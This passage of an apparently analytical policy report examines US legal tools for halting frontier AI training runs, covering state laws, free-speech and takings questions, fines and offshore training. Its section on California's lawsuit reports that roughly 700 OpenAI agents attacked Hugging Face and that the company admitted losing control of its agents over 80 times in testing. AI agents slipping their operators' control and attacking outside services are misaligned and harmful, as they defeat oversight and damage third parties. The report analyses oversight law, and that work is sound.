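| DPA Title VII | No, except by voluntary agreement | Gathers information |
| IEEPA | Not without a foreign transaction | Blocks foreign customers and sales |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Only on a strained reading, in war or emergency | Closes radio equipment |
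| Export controls | No, but they could remove foreign staff | Restrict chips, software and access to models |
| Contract conditions | Only for companies that want the contracts | Require safety tests and reports |

### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

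None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model. Even if an Illinois auditor reported that a developer was ignoring its own safety framework, the training run could continue. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, came closer to creating a power to stop a run. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to have a way of shutting a model down in place before they began training it.

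SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's published framework commits it to halt training at a certain danger level, continuing would break the law, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’* (2025) describes a letter from 36 attorneys general objecting to the attempt. Congress left the provision out. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in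 court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute. A federal law could, and if it required only disclosure, it might also prevent California from adopting the cap on recursive self-improvement that its officials recommended.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws rather than SB 53, whose reporting threshold the attack hadn't met. One prohibits unfair competition, including misleading the public. The other concerns public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to end the nuisance. Because both laws apply to every kind of business, the case might survive a federal override aimed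 only at AI laws.

The nuisance claim matters because it covers what OpenAI does before it sells anything. California alleges that the company removed safeguards while training and testing models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with known flaws. It also says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If California wins, a judge could require better isolation and monitoring, and might stop some kinds of training until OpenAI had them. Such an order would be much harder to get under the FTC's unfairness test, which requires injury to consumers. But California's evidence is about poor safeguards, so it would not easily support a limit on the size of OpenAI's models.

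Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. One of them, Florida, also sued its chief executive, according to the state Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

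The case also shows how slowly a state learns what happened. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, 118 days before the lawsuit, and in that time the 100,000-chip cluster could have completed four runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### Free speech

Congress could pass a moratorium instead of stretching old laws, but developers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that export rules on encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Developers could also argue that deciding how a model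 answers is an editorial choice, a question Rozenshtein considers unsettled. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

The government would reply that it was limiting an activity, regardless of what the resulting model might output. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards, courts have allowed laws that incidentally burden expression if they serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing it and restrict it no more than necessary. Bullock and colleagues add that model weights may have less protection than source code, because weights direct a computer and people can't read them. This is a fairly strong defence of a limit on training compute.

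A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a compute limit, because scientific papers plainly communicate ideas. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Congress could put the research ban in a separate part of the law and state that the compute limit should remain in force if a court struck the ban down.

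### Compensation for idle chips

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and owners might argue that a moratorium had taken their data centers. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 18 months would cost about $2.6 billion in lost rent, nearly the purchase price of the chips.

Government lawyers would cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused compensation to gold mine owners because the government had only stopped them from mining and had not taken possession of the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges in such cases weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

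Chip owners would probably lose a claim for compensation if a moratorium still let them run existing models, because they would keep much of their income. Their claim would be far stronger if officials destroyed the chips or took over a cluster for the government's own work.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

The Sanders–Casar bill lets a secretary define "advanced" AI, so developers would argue that Congress had given away its power to make law. The Supreme Court requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates such decisions. This standard is lenient. The Court last used it to strike down a federal statute in 1935, and in 2025 the Court upheld broad powers for the Federal Communications Commission.

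A more serious danger is that judges would read the department's powers narrowly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If the law only allowed the department to "regulate" advanced AI, a court could decide that this didn't include stopping all training. Congress could prevent this by expressly authorising a halt, writing the first compute threshold into the law and listing the evidence that would let the department lower it.

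A developer that challenged the order in court might finish its run even if it eventually lost. A federal judge could suspend the order with a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same period. The 28-day total is one day shorter than the example run. Government lawyers could ask the judge to keep the chips idle until a full hearing, or at least to forbid anyone to use the finished model.

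### A million dollars a day

Several of the bills described earlier would fine companies about $1 million a day. Over a 90-day training run, that comes to

90 × $1 million = $90 million

Renting the 100,000 H100s for the same period would cost $432 million, so the fine would raise the chip bill by about 21%. OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, or about $55 million a day. At that rate, the fine would equal less than two days' revenue.

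A company might also escape detection. Breaking the rule pays, on average, when

gain > chance of being caught × fine

If an illegal run would bring in an extra $500 million and the chance of being caught was one in three, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to deter the company. Spread over 90 days, that is nearly $17 million a day. Fines tied to revenue come closer to that amount. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a general-purpose model provider's worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

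California's penalties are much smaller. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by OpenAI. If a judge counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, the total would be $1.75 million. The state's demand that OpenAI surrender the profits from its allegedly risky practices could cost far more, though the parties would have to work out which profits those were.

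Courts can fine a developer that disobeys an order and increase the fine each day. In 2023 a judge set a penalty for Twitter of $50,000 that doubled each day, and fined the company $350,000 for handing over data three days late. If a judge started at $1 million and doubled it daily, a developer would owe just over $1 billion after ten days. A court could also order the cloud company to cut off the developer's access to the chips, which would stop the run even if the developer was willing to pay the fines.

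The threat of prison gives executives a personal reason to comply, because a company can't serve the sentence for them. The DPA's maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, while the Sanders–Casar bill allows up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so they need reliable records of what the chips were doing.

Dissolving an AI developer would wipe out its shareholders' investment, but governments might hesitate to do it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after US prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. Dissolution would also disrupt the hospitals and businesses that use the developer's models, and somebody would have to take custody of the weights. If the court sold them to a competitor,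 the forbidden model would remain in use.

### Work abroad, published weights and government projects

A developer could respond to an American order by moving the run to another country. For a one-trillion-parameter model, a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about three hours. Moving the chips would take far longer, so the developer would need access to an existing large data center abroad.

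Congress could apply the moratorium to American companies and citizens wherever they train, but it would have to do so expressly, because courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country. It could follow the example of export rules, which already require Americans to obtain a licence before supporting certain weapons and chip projects abroad. Under those rules, "support" includes doing any job that a person knows may help. The government could punish a parent company in California for a run in another country, but it would have little power over foreign researchers who resigned and joined a foreign developer.

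Published weights are harder to control, because people in many countries may already have copies. Export controls generally don't cover software that is freely available to the public, so officials would have to act before publication, and a company could then object that they were restraining its speech. A moratorium could forbid Americans from training a published model further, but the work needs little equipment. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about six months, and that is the most MIRI's draft would allow for an existing model.

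Government projects may be exempt. A state generally can't stop a federal agency from training a model, and a federal moratorium might not cover the military unless Congress said so. The Defense Production Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying orders under the act. If the Pentagon placed a compulsory order for a stronger model, a developer could argue that it had to train one despite the moratorium. Congress would need to rule out that argument in the moratorium itself.
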